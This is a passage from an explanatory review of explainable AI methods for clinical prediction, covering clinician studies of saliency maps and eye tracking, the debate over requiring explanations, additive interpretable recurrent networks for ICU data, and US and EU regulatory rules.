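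*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) reviewed studies that involved clinicians or other users and found a low risk of bias in only eight (15.7%). In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone and 87.7% with the AI's prediction. Adding a saliency map brought this to 88.5%, but that gain was not statistically significant. In another, 118 people without medical expertise compared three kinds of explanation. Counterfactuals, which show how an image would have to differ to change the prediction, did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but people can feel that they understand a model better without making better decisions.

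Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, studied how doctors respond to explanations of unsafe advice. They put 19 intensive care doctors in a simulated hospital room with a mannequin, a nurse and a vital signs monitor. Each doctor prescribed doses, saw a recommendation with four explanations beside it, and could then change the prescription. Some recommendations were deliberately unsafe. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where the doctors looked.

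The doctors' eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Nearly all the extra attention went to the recommendation. They looked at each explanation 94 times in unsafe cases and 75 times in safe ones, but the study was too small to confirm this difference. Their final vasopressor doses differed from the recommendation by an average of 0.30 µg/kg/min when the advice was unsafe and 0.04 when it was safe. The doctors thus seem to have rejected many of the dangerous doses, with no clear sign that they needed the explanations to do so. Fluid doses did not follow this pattern, differing from the recommendation by 155 ml/h when the advice was unsafe and 171 ml/h when it was safe. These dose differences also depend on how far the advice was from the doctor's first choice, so they are only a rough measure of reliance.

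After the simulation, the doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, a much more favorable result than in the 2023 experiment. But their ratings did not match how often they had looked at each explanation. Relative to its size on the screen, the panel of similar cases from the training data got the most attention but the lowest rating, 1.4. The ranking of important variables, which is closest to what a mask provides, got the least attention.

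These experiments involved images, single recommendations or short lists of variables, so their results apply only partly to masks over a time series. A biased model is probably harder to spot from a mask than from a heat map. If a heat map highlights a patient's shoulder instead of the lungs, a doctor can see that something is wrong. A mask that marks lactate doesn't show whether the network relied on the test result or on the fact that the test was ordered. But a doctor on a ward, unlike one reading a written case, follows the same patient for hours, sees how earlier alarms turned out, and can order another lactate test.

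### The case against explanations, and the replies

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current methods are unlikely to give health workers justified trust, make individual decisions transparent or protect patients from bias. One reason is that a heat map shows where a model found its evidence but leaves the reader to guess what the evidence was. Masks have the same limitation. If a mask marks a blood pressure at hour 30, the value may have mattered because it was low, because it was falling, or because a nurse recorded it at an unusual time. The doctor will probably assume the reason that makes the most medical sense. Ghassemi and colleagues would prefer that hospitals validate models thoroughly, on their own patients and on patients elsewhere, and they oppose requiring explanations before a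 model can be used.

*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar case against requiring explanations. For a black-box model, such a rule in effect requires a second method to explain the model after the fact. According to Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding", because users falsely believe they understand the model better.

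One reply is that validation can miss shortcuts that explanations expose, as with the drugs for high blood pressure in Grout and colleagues' network. Ghassemi accepts this use of explanations. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's article about one of Ghassemi's talks, concludes that explanations can and should be used to audit and monitor AI systems. Unlike a doctor with one patient, an auditor can inspect thousands of masks, repeat the test with other baseline values and retrain the network.

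In the 2023 dosing experiment, doctors moved their prescriptions towards an unexplained recommendation as much as towards an explained one. This counts against another reply, which is that doctors will ignore a model they can't question, so an accurate black box may help patients less than a slightly worse model they understand. The reply is still plausible, and the clinicians in Toronto said much the same.

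The methods may also have improved since 2021. Some of the newer ones were more faithful than older ones in Yeo and colleagues' tests, but no trial has shown that any of them helps clinicians catch a network's mistakes. Some developers are as cautious as the sceptics. FIT's designers called it unsafe to use without further testing. On present evidence, the sceptics have the better case against relying on these explanations for decisions about individual patients, though their opponents have a good case for using them in audits.

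### Models that people can read directly

A model simple enough to read needs no separate explanation. In the Health Exec article, Pearson quotes Babic and colleagues as saying that a less accurate but interpretable model may be preferable where fair procedure matters. Whether such a model suits patient records depends on how much accuracy it gives up.

The recurrent network of Rahman and colleagues, which keeps a separate hidden state for each variable, can be read in this way. Its prediction, in log-odds, is a sum of one contribution per variable:

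$$\ln\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = b + \sum_{d} w_d\,\hat{h}_{t,d}.$$

Here $p_t$ is the risk at time $t$, $\hat{h}_{t,d}$ is the hidden state of variable $d$, $w_d$ is a fixed weight and $b$ is a constant. The model calculates the contributions itself, so nobody has to search for a mask or choose a replacement value. Plots of each variable's contribution against its value showed the predicted need for treatment rising with heart rate and lactate and falling with blood pressure.

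The network was compared with other models at predicting from six hours of data whether a patient would need treatment for unstable circulation, such as a vasopressor or a transfusion, and at predicting death in hospital.

| Model | AUC, treatment (eICU) | AUC, death (PhysioNet 2012) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on summary values | 0.797 | 0.834 |
| Boosted decision trees on summary values | 0.848 | 0.844 |
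| GRU-D | 0.860 | 0.849 |
| GRU with missingness indicators and time gaps | 0.862 | 0.855 |
| Additive recurrent network | 0.862 | 0.846 |

By these figures, the readable network predicts almost as well as the competing networks. But Rahman and colleagues gave the competing networks only as many hidden states as there were input variables, to keep all the models similar in size. Larger versions might have predicted better.

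The main drawback is that an additive model can't represent cases where one variable's effect depends on another. In the heart rate and lactate example, the risk of death might be 0.10 for patients with neither sign, 0.20 with only a fast heart rate, 0.25 with only a raised lactate and 0.60 with both. Compared with having neither sign, a fast heart rate alone multiplies the odds of death by 2.25 and a raised lactate alone multiplies them by 3. An additive model that gets the first three groups right must multiply these two effects, so it gives patients with both signs odds of 0.75, or a risk of 0.43, which underestimates the risk for the sickest group.

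Developers can supply important combinations by hand. Rahman and colleagues included the shock index (heart rate divided by systolic blood pressure), and it ranked near the top of the inputs in their network. This may be one reason the network performed about as well as the others. But this only works for combinations doctors already know, and ordinary recurrent networks are attractive partly because they can find others.

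The network has no missingness indicators, because Rahman and colleagues wanted it to learn about patients, not staff habits. Some information about those habits still gets in, because a variable's contribution fades after its last measurement. If nurses check a worrying patient's blood pressure more often, its contribution stays closer to full strength. When two variables overlap, training may also give most of the weight to one, and the curves will then understate the other.

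Rahman and colleagues point out that experts can correct such a model. If it has learned that a dangerous clinical finding lowers the risk, a developer can reverse the sign of that variable's weight. This is easy, but the altered model needs testing again because the other weights were trained alongside the original one.

Other designs make only part of the model readable. *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution* (Bakumenko, Hoelscher and Smith, 2025) combines an LSTM that processes 48 hours of measurements with a language model for the clinical notes. A logistic regression turns their two outputs into one risk of death. The combined model had an AUC of 0.891, compared with 0.876 for the better of the two alone. If the measurements add 1.2 to a patient's log-odds and the notes add 0.4, the measurements account for exactly three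 quarters of the 1.6 total.

This split can be useful, because a doctor who sees that most of the risk came from the notes knows that the prediction largely reflects colleagues' opinions. It doesn't show which measurement mattered. To find that out, Bakumenko and colleagues apply integrated gradients to the LSTM with a baseline of zeros, so the explanation of the time series has the same weaknesses as for any other LSTM.

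Developers also use the word "interpretable" more loosely. *TA-RNN-Medical-Hybrid* (Jafari, Zamanifar and Farhadi, 2026) adds attention weights over visits and diseases to a recurrent model that predicts death in intensive care. It presents the weights as clinically meaningful explanations and supports this with a qualitative analysis of them. Attention weights in recurrent networks are less direct evidence of how a model reached its prediction than the contributions in an additive model.

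### What regulators require

US and EU rules both have provisions to help clinicians judge a system's output, but neither requires a mask. Under US law, decision-support software can avoid regulation as a medical device only if it meets several conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations instead of relying mainly on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. Software that analyses signals or patterns from monitoring equipment does not qualify for the exemption, so a network that reads continuous vital signs may need FDA review however well it explains its predictions. The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that users can interpret the output and overseers can guard against relying on it too much. These duties will apply from December 2027 to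 uses that the Act lists, such as emergency triage, and from August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices.
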